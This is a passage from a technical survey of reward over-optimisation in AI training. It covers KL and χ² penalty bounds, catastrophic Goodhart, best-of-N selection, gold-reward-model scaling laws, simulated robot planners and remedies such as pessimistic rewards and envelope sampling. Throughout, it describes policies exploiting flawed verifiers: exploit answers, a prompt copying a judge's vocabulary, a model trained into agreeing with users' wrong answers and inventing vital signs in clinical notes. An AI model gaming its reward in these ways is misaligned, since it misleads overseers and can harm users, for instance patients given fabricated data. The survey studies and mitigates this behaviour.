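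The bound comes from the formula for the largest possible J, which is β·log Z. Apply it with a temperature of 1 and with t·(Δ − E_ref[Δ]) as the reward, for some t > 0. Since no policy exceeds the maximum,

t·(E_π[Δ] − E_ref[Δ]) − KL(π‖π_ref) ≤ σ²t²/2.

Moving the KL term to the right and dividing by t limits the change in average error to KL/t + σ²t/2. The best choice of t is √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

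verifier gain − true gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)).

For normally distributed errors, the KL bound is much tighter than the χ² bound. Suppose all answers are equally good and the errors are normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. At β = 0.05, the Boltzmann policy has a KL divergence of 2 from π_ref, and the verifier overrates its answers by 0.2 on average, which is exactly the KL bound. The χ² bound is 0.73.

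However, the constant σ can be far larger than the standard deviation. In the opening example, the standard deviation is 0.0015, but the smallest σ that satisfies the condition is 0.285. The KL divergence of π̃ from π_ref is 13.8, so the bound is about 1.5, large enough to allow the collapse. This KL is modest for a policy that nearly always gives an answer with a one-in-a-million probability under π_ref. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty is 0.69, less than the one point of verifier reward gained from the flawed answer. The χ² divergence of the same policy is nearly a million.

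### Heavy tails and catastrophic Goodhart

No constant σ exists for heavy-tailed errors, which are errors whose probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential exp(−at) with a > 0. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed, because some policies reach an arbitrarily high verifier reward with a KL divergence from π_ref close to zero, yet have no better true reward than π_ref.

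One construction raises the total probability of answers with errors above a threshold t to c/t, for some constant c. Each of these errors exceeds t, so together they contribute at least c to the average error. The resulting KL divergence is about (c/t)·log[(c/t)/P(error > t)]. If the error is heavy-tailed, the logarithm grows more slowly than t along a suitable sequence of increasing thresholds, so the KL divergence approaches zero along that sequence.

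In the table, errors start at 1, exceed t with probability 1/t³ under π_ref, and c = 1.

| Threshold t | Probability of a larger error under π_ref | Probability under the new policy | Rise in average error | KL | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10⁻³ | 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.37 | 9.8 |
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 1.5 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.001 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.5 | 0.00003 | 1,000,000 |

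At t = 1,000, the new policy behaves like π_ref 99.9% of the time, so its true reward barely changes. A larger c can make the rise in verifier reward arbitrarily large, and the KL divergence still vanishes. The χ² divergence grows along the same sequence, so a χ² penalty would rule these policies out.

With such a reward, the sum Z is infinite at every temperature and J̃ has no maximum. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that real training might not end in one of these low-KL policies, because other policies also reach very high values of J̃ and the outcome depends on the training process. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, then expected true reward grows without limit as β approaches zero. They doubt that independence holds in practice.

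*Catastrophic Goodhart* examines the tails of the scores from two reward models, Starling 7B and a 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. The scores were roughly normal for Pythia on 30,000 random token sequences and for Starling on 16,000 sequences from a Llama chat model. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to classify. The best sequence found in a direct search for high scores scored 2.24, compared with 0.33 for typical chat answers, but it was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would raise the KL divergence by 13.35 and the average score by only about 0.02. These results suggest that the tails are light, but the evidence is indirect because the theorem concerns the error and the experiments measured the score.

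A pass/fail verifier can't produce catastrophic Goodhart in this strict sense. Its errors never exceed 1, and by Pinsker's inequality a policy with a KL divergence of 0.01 from π_ref differs from it by at most 0.07 in total variation, so the policy's average error can be only slightly larger than π_ref's. This guarantee only protects policies very close to π_ref. The opening example also has bounded errors, and its true reward collapses at a KL of 13.8.

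Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, cover the range between normal and very heavy tails. They assume that the probability of a value above t falls at least as fast as exp(−(t/K)^θ), up to a constant factor. Normal tails have θ = 2, and values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails. In place of KL they use the Rényi divergence of order α > 1,

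D_α(π‖π_ref) = log E_ref[w^α]/(α − 1).

The Rényi divergence of order α approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, and at α = 2 it equals log(1 + χ²). A higher order gives more weight to large values of the probability ratio w.

The gain in verifier reward is provably at most of order (D_α + constant)^(1/θ), where D_α is the Rényi divergence of order α from π_ref. The same bound applies to the error, so limiting the Rényi divergence keeps both finite even when limiting KL does not. The bound is weaker for heavier tails, and at θ = 1/2 it grows with the square of the divergence. It does not fall to zero even when the policy stays at π_ref, so it rules out unlimited inflation but is of little use for small changes in the policy. The optimal weights are proportional to max(0, r̃ − c)^(1/(α−1)), which for α = 2 are the linear weights of Bakshi and Bose. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues,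 Rényi divergences of higher order reduced the inflation of extreme scores compared with KL, both on rewards made heavy-tailed artificially and in attacks on a reward model.

### Choosing the best of N samples

A system can also optimise a verifier's score without training, by sampling N answers from π_ref and returning the one with the highest score. This also defines a policy, so the same bounds apply. If no two answers have the same score, an answer that outscores a fraction u of π_ref's answers has weight w = N·u^(N−1). The KL divergence from π_ref is then log N − (N − 1)/N, while χ² is (N − 1)²/(2N − 1), or about N/2. At N = 1,000, these are 5.9 and 499. The gap between the verifier gain and the true gain can therefore grow like σ_e·√(N/2).

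In the opening example, choosing the best of 1,000 answers almost never returns the flawed one, and expected true reward stays at 0.4995. With a million samples, the flawed answer appears 63% of the time, and expected true reward falls to 0.18. At that sample size, the verifier overrates the returned answers by 0.95 on average, close to the bound of 1.06.

More samples also improve the chance of finding a good answer. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, weigh the two effects through regret, which is the shortfall in expected true reward compared with some target policy. How hard the target is to reach depends on its coverage coefficient C = 1 + χ², measured from π_ref. For a target that gives only correct answers, and otherwise draws like π_ref, C is one over the reference policy's probability of being correct, so it is 10 for the bag of balls. Writing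 e for the root-mean-square error, they bound the regret of best-of-N by roughly

C/N + e·√N,

leaving out logarithms, constants and the range of the rewards. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because the sample reaches further into the rare answers. The best N is about (C/e)^(2/3), and the regret is then about (C·e²)^(1/3).

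The same paper also proves that no method that works from samples and scores can guarantee a regret below ¼·√C·e. Best-of-N gets close to this limit if N is well chosen and the target never raises any answer's probability by much more than a factor of C. A target that gives only correct answers meets the second condition. For targets with more uneven weights, best-of-N's regret can be well above the limit. With C = 10 and e = 0.001, the best-of-N rate is about 0.02, compared with 0.003 for √C·e.

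Bakshi and Bose reach a similar conclusion about choosing the best from a fixed set of N options. The guaranteed gain over the average option is the top score's lead over the average minus s·√(N − 1). For normally distributed scores, the lead grows only like √(2·log N), so for any s above zero the guarantee is negative once N is large enough.

Smoothed best-of-N picks one of the N answers at random, with probability proportional to exp(r̃/β). It is equivalent to the Gumbel-noise method of Jain and colleagues and approaches the Boltzmann policy as N grows. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, show that its KL divergence from π_ref is at most

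log[N/(1 + (N − 1)·exp(−R/β))],

where rewards lie between 0 and R. This never exceeds R/β. At β = 0.2 and R = 1 the limit is 5 for any number of samples, so extra samples stop adding to the search strength.

The regret bound of Aminian and colleagues measures the verifier's error by √(β·log E_ref[exp(Δ²/β)]), where β is the temperature. This measure is close to the root-mean-square error at high temperatures and approaches the largest error as β goes to zero, so rare large errors count for more at low temperatures. In the opening example, it is 0.003 at β = 1 and 1.25 at β = 0.05. In an experiment they ran with a weak reward model, smoothing reduced the damage from a large N.

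For normally distributed errors, Jain and colleagues show that smoothed selection with enough samples has a regret of about β·C + e²/β + √C·e. At the best temperature, β = e/√C, this matches Huang and colleagues' lower bound up to a constant. The assumption of normally distributed errors is essential. In the opening example, e is 0.0015 and C is at least 1, so the formula gives a temperature of 0.0015 or lower, but the flawed answer takes over once the temperature falls below 0.072.

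### The case for χ² regularisation and its price

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak to prevent this kind of failure, and propose a χ² penalty. A short calculation shows why χ² suits errors that are small on average. Let π_χ be the policy that maximises expected verifier reward minus (λ/2)·χ², and write χ²_π for the divergence of a policy π from π_ref. By the change-of-measure bound, the true gain of π_χ is at least its verifier gain minus σ_e times the square root of its own χ². That last product is never more than (λ/2) times its χ² plus σ_e²/(2λ), so the penalty already in the objective covers all of the possible error except σ_e²/(2λ). Since π_χ maximises the objective, we can replace it with any other policy π, and applying the change-of-measure bound again to π gives

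true gain of π_χ ≥ true gain of π − σ_e·√χ²_π − (λ/2)·χ²_π − σ_e²/(2λ).

The right-hand side depends on the divergence of the comparison policy π, not on that of π_χ. Setting π = π_ref shows that training lowers true reward by at most σ_e²/(2λ). With λ = σ_e/√χ²_π, the shortfall against π is at most 2σ_e·√χ²_π, which has the same form as the lower bound for all methods. A KL penalty does not give this kind of guarantee, because a policy with a small KL divergence can have a very large χ².

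The two penalties also differ in how much a single answer's probability can rise. If the scores span a range R, the Boltzmann formula can multiply an answer's probability by up to exp(R/β), whereas the χ² penalty's linear weights never exceed 1 + R/λ. The weights average 1, so at least one answer has a weight of 1 or less, and any other answer's weight exceeds that one by at most R/λ. With R = 1 and both parameters at 0.05, the limits are 485 million and 21. In the opening example, the χ² penalty raises the flawed answer's probability from one in a million to 21 in a million, and expected true reward falls by 0.00001.

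Huang, Zhan and colleagues add the χ² penalty to direct preference optimisation (DPO) by replacing log(π/π_ref) with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). They prove that the number of labelled comparisons needed to match a good policy then depends only on the coverage of that policy. With methods such as DPO, it can depend on the coverage of the worst-covered policy the model could represent. The ideal penalty weight depends on quantities the developer doesn't know, and the researchers say it is unclear how to set the weight from data.

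Experimental evidence that a χ² penalty works better than a KL penalty in language models is weaker than the theoretical case. Laidlaw and colleagues trained on a small reward model and used a larger one as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16. With the best setting of each penalty, the median over five runs was 16.81 for KL and 16.94 for χ². This difference is small compared with the standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, but both penalties did much better than training without one.

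The drawback of χ² regularisation is that it also limits how much training raises the probability of rare answers that deserve their high scores. Suppose the verifier gives every correct answer 1 and every wrong answer 0, and β = λ = 0.05.

| Probability of a correct answer under π_ref | With the KL penalty | With the χ² penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | nearly 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | nearly 1 | 0.21 |
| 0.001 | nearly 1 | 0.02 |
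| 10⁻⁶ | 0.998 | 0.00002 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.33 | 0.00000002 |

A KL penalty has the same drawback, but for much rarer answers. *SAGE* (2026) shows that if π_ref earns a positive reward with probability p, the total variation distance between the Boltzmann policy and π_ref is at most (exp(R/β) − 1)·p. At β = 0.05 and R = 1, if π_ref gives a correct answer with probability 10⁻¹², that probability can therefore rise by at most 0.0005.

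The χ² penalty can't suppress the flawed answer while allowing a rare correct one, because its weights depend only on the scores and on π_ref. Lowering λ weakens the penalty on both. How low λ can safely go depends on the verifier's average error. Suppose σ_e is 0.0015 and π_ref is correct once in a thousand attempts. If λ is chosen for a target policy that is always correct, the trained policy's expected true reward is within 0.095 of the target's. If π_ref is correct only once in a million attempts, the same formula allows a shortfall of 3, which guarantees nothing when rewards lie between 0 and 1. A lower bound from Huang, Block and colleagues implies that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about 0.375 for every verifier with that average error and every target policy whose answers are that rare under π_ref.

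## Over-optimisation: when true reward rises and then falls

A penalty sets how far a policy moves toward the answers its verifier prefers. As the policy moves further, true reward often rises at first and then falls. Over-optimisation is the stretch in which true reward falls while verifier reward keeps rising. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 9*, when models are trained on human preferences, the training reward often climbs steadily, so the run looks healthy, while scores on other evaluations peak and then decline.

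### Telling it apart from other errors

Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a test that compares two successive points in a run. The run is over-optimising if verifier reward is higher at the later point and an independent measurement of true reward is lower.

The gap between the two rewards at a single point is not enough to show over-optimisation. A verifier that adds 0.3 to every score has a gap of 0.3 for every policy but, as before, does no harm. The gap also depends on the score's units, so Wahi warns against comparing raw gaps between unrelated benchmarks and recommends reporting both rewards separately. If the two rewards share a scale, it also helps to report how much the gap has grown since the starting policy.

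True reward can also level off without falling. In a production system that Wahi describes, a revised prompt exploited a judge by copying its preferred vocabulary. The judge's pass rate for the system's explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system's true performance, measured by its precision in identifying defects, stayed the same.

Goodhart's law is broader than over-optimisation. It takes its name from the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote about British monetary policy in 1975, and its usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, apply a taxonomy by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that distinguishes four versions of the law:

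| Version | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Regressional | The score contains noise, so high-scoring answers are partly just lucky |
| Extremal | The score tracks quality on typical answers but not on unusual ones |
| Causal | The score rewards a feature, such as length, that accompanies quality without producing it |
| Adversarial | The policy actively manipulates the score |

The regressional version alone need not cause over-optimisation. If the score is the true reward r plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then each extra point of score corresponds to an average increase in true reward of Var(r)/(Var(r) + Var(noise)), which is half a point when the two variances are equal. Average true reward then rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute the declines they observed mainly to the extremal version.

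### Why true reward turns

The earlier example of the padded solutions used the rule that true reward changes at the rate of its covariance with verifier reward. The rule follows from how probabilities change along the Boltzmann path. Write a for 1/β, π_a for the Boltzmann policy for the verifier's reward, and E_a for an average over its answers. Differentiating the formula for π_a gives

d log π_a(y)/da = r̃(y) − E_a[r̃].

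An answer gains probability while its score is above the current average and loses probability once the average has passed it. Multiplying each answer's change in probability by its true reward and summing gives the covariance identity:

dE_a[r]/da = E_a[r·(r̃ − E_a[r̃])] = Cov_a(r, r̃).

True reward rises exactly as long as the two rewards are positively correlated over the answers that the policy currently gives.

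Suppose π_ref gives ordinary answers with probability 0.90, good answers with probability 0.0999 and exploits with probability 0.0001. The true reward and the verifier's reward are both 0 for ordinary answers and 1 for good ones. An exploit has a true reward of 0, but the verifier gives it 1.5. Expected true reward therefore equals the probability of a good answer.

| 1/β | Ordinary answers | Good answers (true reward) | Exploits | Verifier reward |
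|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.0001 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.93 | 0.01 | 0.95 |
| 6.5 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.0004 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 1.06 |
| 15 | 0.000001 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1.32 |
| 20 | nearly 0 | 0.04 | 0.96 | 1.48 |

The covariance here equals the probability of a good answer times (1 − average verifier reward). It changes sign when the average verifier reward reaches 1, at 1/β ≈ 6.5. Above that value, good answers score below average and lose probability to exploits. Under π_ref the two rewards have a correlation of 0.999, because exploits are too rare there to affect it.

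Small changes to the verifier change the curve. If it scored exploits at 1 instead of 1.5, the average score could never exceed 1, and true reward would level off at 0.999. A pass/fail verifier that accepts every good answer also can't score an exploit above a good answer.

True reward can also fall from the start. Wahi computes an example with five possible answers and a reference policy whose true reward is 0.31. If the verifier overrates two rare answers, true reward climbs to about 0.67 on the Boltzmann path and then drops to 0.40. If it instead overrates the most common answer, the covariance is negative under the reference policy, so optimisation lowers true reward immediately. Wahi also cites an analysis by Khalaf and colleagues in which true reward can fall first and improve later.

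### Measuring the curve with a gold reward model

Measuring such a curve with human raters would take many judgments at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the gold model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these pairs and kept the rest for testing. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each smaller model, using PPO or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold model's score. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one set of experiments.

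The gold score rose and then fell under both methods. With d for √KL(π‖π_ref), and the starting policy's score set to zero, two formulas fitted the results:

- best-of-n: gold score = d·(u − v·d)
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d·(u − v·log d)

The constant u sets the early gain, and v sets how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model. The best-of-n score peaks at d = u/(2v) and the reinforcement learning score at d = exp(u/v − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, then found that it also held with up to 60,000.

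The value of v fell smoothly as reward models got larger, while in reinforcement learning a single value of u fitted all sizes. Even a modest fall in v can raise the peak considerably. If u is 1, lowering v from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79. More training data for the reward model also gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

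Policy size had little effect on over-optimisation. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. But its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was almost the same.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to DPO and similar methods. The formula from reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4-judged win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Correcting the objective for answer length did not remove the decline.

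A gold model is only a substitute for human judgment. Gao and colleagues noted that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels people give and what they want. They also expected their policies to be too weak to use adversarial strategies, and warned that the formulas might break down for stronger policies.

### Why √KL is a natural axis

Gao and colleagues did not derive their axis from theory. In the LessWrong discussion of *scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, one of the researchers explained that they used KL mostly because earlier work had. But the covariance identity gives a reason for the square root. When a is small, the true gain is about a·Cov(r, r̃), while the KL divergence from π_ref is about a²·Var(r̃)/2. Solving for a and substituting gives

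true gain ≈ √2·ρ·σ_r·√KL,

where ρ is the correlation of the two rewards under π_ref and σ_r is the standard deviation of the true reward. True reward therefore starts out as a straight line in √KL. Its slope depends on how well the verifier ranks the answers that π_ref gives, as Bakshi and Bose point out. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't hold there, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge.

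The initial slope of true reward does not predict the turning point. In the three-answer example, true reward at first rises almost as steeply as it would with a perfect verifier, but it still ends at 0.04.

KL also isn't a consistent measure of optimisation across methods. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning needed far more KL than best-of-n, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the score from the reward model used for training.

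### Robots that plan against a learned reward

The clearest recent measurements come from simulated robots. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose studied a planner that takes the place of the trained policy. At each step, it samples 256 short action sequences around the plan of a cloned policy, which imitates recorded behaviour. A learned scorer rates each sequence, and the planner weights it by exp(score/λ), so the search is a Boltzmann policy with temperature λ. The robot carries out the first action of the weighted average. "Gentle" search has λ = 3 and "hard" search has λ = 0.01.

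The tasks included two walking robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, and a robot arm that opens a drawer, slides a plate or opens a window. Crowd workers compared clips of the walkers. For the arm, the labels came from a noisy synthetic teacher or from the two researchers, who judged pairs of clips without knowing which was better.

| True return | HalfCheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 synthetic labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 synthetic labels |
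|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Hard search with the true reward | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Harder search lowered true return in all five settings. In the worst setting, return fell 76% below the cloned policy's, and the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs. The drop in Hopper can't be attributed entirely to the scorer, because hard search also did badly there when it used the true reward. In the window task, by contrast, return rose from 295 without search to between 375 and 392 with hard search.

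The scorers agreed with held-out labels 75% to 97% of the time in the settings where search did harm, so the usual accuracy check did not reveal the problem. The most accurate scorer, trained on human labels, produced the worst result. The researcher who labelled those pairs had called 55 of the 300 ties. When Bakshi and Bose instead ordered all 300 pairs by true return, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. With only the clear pairs, it never did, even when they were ordered correctly. The planner needs to rank close alternatives correctly, and a test on clear cases does little to measure that ability.

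A scorer's correlation with true return, measured over the plans the planner actually considers, is a better check than its held-out accuracy. The drawer scorer with 500 synthetic labels had a held-out accuracy of 0.88 but a correlation of only 0.07. In 11 of 13 settings, this correlation predicted the initial slope of true return against √KL to within 6%.

The curves also differed in shape. For the walkers, true reward rose and then fell, with peaks near √KL = 1. On the drawer and plate tasks with 500 labels, it fell from the start. On the plate task and with human labels, harder search even lowered the scorer's estimate of the episode the robot carried out. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner was choosing plans that looked good in advance but not once it planned again. Measured over whole episodes, these cases do not meet Wahi's test for over-optimisation, although the search still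 did harm.

None of the fixes worked best everywhere:

| True return | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Drawer, synthetic | Drawer, human | Plate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard search, no fix | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| χ² weights on the mean of five scorers | 485 | 448 | 538 | 219 | 360 |
| Mean of five scorers minus their standard deviation | 295 | 374 | 801 | 261 | 406 |
| Automatic temperature | 521 | 569 | 650 | 262 | 662 |
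| Temperature calibrated on 100 ranked pairs | 357 | 539 | 840 | 852 | 959 |

Subtracting the scorers' standard deviation helped when the planner reached states on which the scorers disagreed. It hardly helped with human labels, because the scorers all made the same error. The calibrated temperature was the safest choice on the arm, partly because the planner searched so little at that setting. With human labels, the calibrated temperature made the planner stop searching altogether.

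Its 100 pairs of plans were also ranked by true return, which a developer would not have. When one researcher ranked the pairs for a scorer trained on their own labels, the drawer opened in only 5 of 10 runs. Rankings by the other researcher led to very little search, and the drawer opened every time. Correcting for ties made the first researcher's rankings safe as well. These results come from small scorers in simulation, with about ten runs in most settings.

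### Labelling the answers that optimisation favours

Another remedy is to label the optimised policy's own outputs. In the three-answer example, 1,000 labelled answers from π_ref have about a 10% chance of including an exploit. At 1/β = 15, almost two thirds of the optimised policy's answers are exploits, so labelling a handful of them would reveal the problem. On the drawer task, Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on the planner's own episodes. The return under hard search rose from 504 to 834, and to 975 when they also subtracted the scorers' standard deviation.

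Developers often do this in rounds, retraining the reward model on answers from the latest policy. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict the benefit but did not test the prediction. If u and v stay the same and each of k rounds covers an equal share of the distance d, the final gold score would rise by v·d·log k. Fresh labels would then reduce the part of the loss that v describes, but not the part caused by noise.

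Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, consider a developer who can afford only a few expert labels before training. The developer draws answers from some distribution q, has experts label them, and uses the labels to correct the judge. Training then uses the corrected reward r̂ and ends at its Boltzmann policy π̂. The loss in regularised value is at most

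J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ (1/(2β))·C·Var_q(r̂ − r).

The coverage factor C is the largest value of π(y)/q(y) over all answers y and all policies π on the path from π̂ to π*. The bound follows from the exact integral for the loss in regularised value, because the variance of the error under any policy on the path is at most C times its variance under q, and integrating the weight λ gives a factor of one half.

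Labelling only ordinary samples can make the coverage factor C very large. If q is π_ref and the labels miss the exploits, the trained policy at β = 0.05 produces exploits 96% of the time, compared with 0.01% under q, so C is at least 9,500. The remaining error has a small variance under q, but the bound multiplies that variance by C.

Envelope sampling uses the q that minimises the worst-case coverage factor. Under q, each answer's probability is proportional to the highest probability it has under the Boltzmann policy for any reward within a certain distance of the judge's scores. One way to sample from q is to draw answers from the policy trained on the uncorrected judge and keep the less likely ones more often.

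Dandapanthula and colleagues tested this on a model that answered trivia questions after a user had suggested a wrong answer. At first the model agreed with the user only 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement, and optimising the judge's scores at β = 0.25 raised the error rate to 37.7%. The error rate was still above 33% after 256 labels on the model's ordinary answers, but 2.1% with 256 labels from envelope sampling. Collecting labels for all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws when sampling from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 when sampling from the model.

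A second experiment trained a model to write clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs. Another language model revised the judge's rubric after seeing eight labelled notes.

| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Trained after labelling ordinary notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
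| Trained after labelling envelope samples | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Envelope sampling prevented the damage, but the notes were hardly better than before training. GPT-5.6 Terra scored the notes' quality because physicians could not review thousands of them. The theory also assumes that the true reward is close to the judge's reward. Dandapanthula and colleagues say a developer typically can't verify this.

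### Pessimistic and uncertain rewards

A developer can lower the scores of answers that the reward model has little basis for judging, even without new labels. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, do this with a second stage of reward-model training. The model must still fit the human comparisons, but it also learns to give lower scores to the answers that best-of-n sampling selects using the model's own scores, so an answer keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it.

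They tested the method on summaries written by a model with 1 billion parameters. Another language model compared each summary with a human one.

| Reward used with PPO | Win rate without a KL penalty | Win rate with a KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 7.2% | 40.2% |
| Pessimistic reward model | 40.8% | 36.0% |

The pessimistic reward made the KL penalty unnecessary. Its best policy had a KL divergence of 114 from the reference, compared with 9.2 for the ordinary reward with a penalty, but the two policies were almost equally good. The method's guarantee holds only if the class of reward models contains the true reward and the comparisons cover a good policy.

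*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead penalises tokens that would be very unlikely in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with a gold model on 75.9% of comparisons when the answers contained no such tokens, and on 58.1% when they did. Training with this penalty prevented gold reward from declining at KL divergences where an ordinary KL penalty did not.

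A third approach replaces the single score with a probability distribution over possible rewards. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a cautious score from it:

effective reward = −β·log E[exp(−r/β)],

where the average is over the possible rewards of one answer. For a normal distribution, this is the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. As β grows, it approaches the mean, and as β goes to zero, it approaches the lowest possible reward. Several common ways of combining an ensemble of reward models are therefore special cases.

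Suppose four of five reward models give an exploit 1.5 and the fifth gives it 0. The mean is 1.2, still above a good answer's score of 1. At β = 0.05 the effective reward is 0.08, well below the good answer's score. The formula for normal distributions would give −2.4, below all five scores. If all five models give the exploit 1.5, the effective reward is also 1.5. The method therefore needs uncertainty estimates that reflect the real error. Hahami and colleagues offer theory but no experiments. In the robot experiments, disagreement between scorers understated the error by a factor of up to 2.8, because all the scorers had learned from the same labels.

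Too much caution can also make a policy ignore which answer scores higher. Standard robust optimisation maximises a policy's worst-case value over all plausible rewards. Wang and colleagues instead minimise worst-case regret, which is how far the policy falls short of the best policy under the same plausible reward. Suppose two answers score 1 and 0.8, and the errors in the two scores add up to at most 0.3. Maximising worst-case value gives each answer half the time, while minimising worst-case regret gives the higher-scoring answer 83% of the time.

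The difference also appeared in training, where the worst-case-value method reached a peak gold reward of 0.79, compared with 1.43 for the regret method and 1.20 for PPO. Two ensemble methods (0.94 and 1.00) and the method of Dai and colleagues (0.96) also peaked below PPO. The policy had only half a billion parameters, so the ranking may not hold for larger models. Wang and colleagues report that every method, including the regret method, can deteriorate once the policy has drifted far enough.

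### What a KL penalty can and can't do

A KL penalty limits the damage in many cases. In the summarisation experiment with the ordinary reward, it raised the win rate from 7.2% to 40.2%. Pinsker's inequality also guarantees that bounded errors do little harm when the policy stays close to π_ref. In the three-answer example, a policy with a KL divergence of 0.02 can widen the gap between verifier reward and true reward by at most 0.15.

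But the penalty depends only on distance from π_ref, not on where the verifier is wrong. Wahi illustrates this with three answers that are equally likely under π_ref and all worth 0, but the verifier scores the second at 1. A policy that gives the first answer 70% of the time and splits the rest evenly has a KL divergence of 0.28, and the verifier overrates it by 0.15. A policy that gives the second answer 40% of the time, the first 33% and the third 27% has a KL divergence of 0.013, but the verifier overrates it by 0.40.

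Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty worked like early stopping. It changed the KL divergence at which a run ended, but at a given divergence, runs with and without the penalty had the same gold score. The penalised runs did score higher on the reward model used for training. Gao and colleagues caution that the lack of improvement in gold score may depend on their training settings.

In the three-answer example, the best temperature is about 0.15, and no temperature gives a true reward above 0.962. Finding the best temperature also requires knowledge of the exploit, since the best temperature would be about 0.12 if exploits were ten times rarer under π_ref. Neither value can be found from verifier reward, which keeps rising as the temperature falls. Correcting the exploit's score from 1.5 to 0 removes the turning point. At β = 0.05, this correction raises true reward from 0.04 to almost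 1 with the same KL penalty.

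## Pass/fail verifiers that err at random

The pass/fail verifiers discussed so far accepted the same wrong answers every time, but others are less consistent. A language model used as a judge may accept an answer on one check and reject it on the next, and a test that depends on timing may sometimes fail a correct program. Training then responds to the average verdict on each answer, which can be informative even when many individual verdicts are wrong.

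### The average verdict and Youden's index

Two numbers describe such a verifier. The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability that it accepts a correct answer, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. Its errors are random if it draws each verdict afresh with these probabilities and nothing else about the answer matters. The average reward is then FPR for a wrong answer and TPR for a correct one. Since r is 0 or 1, one formula covers both:

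average of r̃(y) = FPR + J_Y·r(y), where J_Y = TPR − FPR.

J_Y is Youden's index, which W. J. Youden proposed in 1950. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that flips a coin. It is also 0 for a verifier that accepts everything, even though that verifier is right 90% of the time if 90% of the answers are correct.

Putting the average verdict into the training objective gives

J̃(π) = FPR + J_Y·[E_π[r] − (β/J_Y)·KL(π‖π_ref)].

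The constant FPR does not affect which policy is best, and neither does the factor in front of the bracket if J_Y is positive. The bracket is the objective for the true reward at temperature β/J_Y. Random errors therefore have the same effect on the optimum as a stronger KL penalty. In the table, π_ref is correct one time in ten and β = 0.2.

| J_Y | Effective temperature β/J_Y | Probability of a correct answer under π̃ |
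|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.94 |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | infinite | 0.10 |
| −0.3 | none | 0.02 |

A verifier with a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 has J_Y = 0.6. It lowers the probability of a correct answer from 0.94 to 0.69 and the regularised value by 0.06. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.12 would undo both losses, because 0.12/0.6 = 0.2. No choice of β could undo the losses from the verifier that always accepts the answer 1/2.

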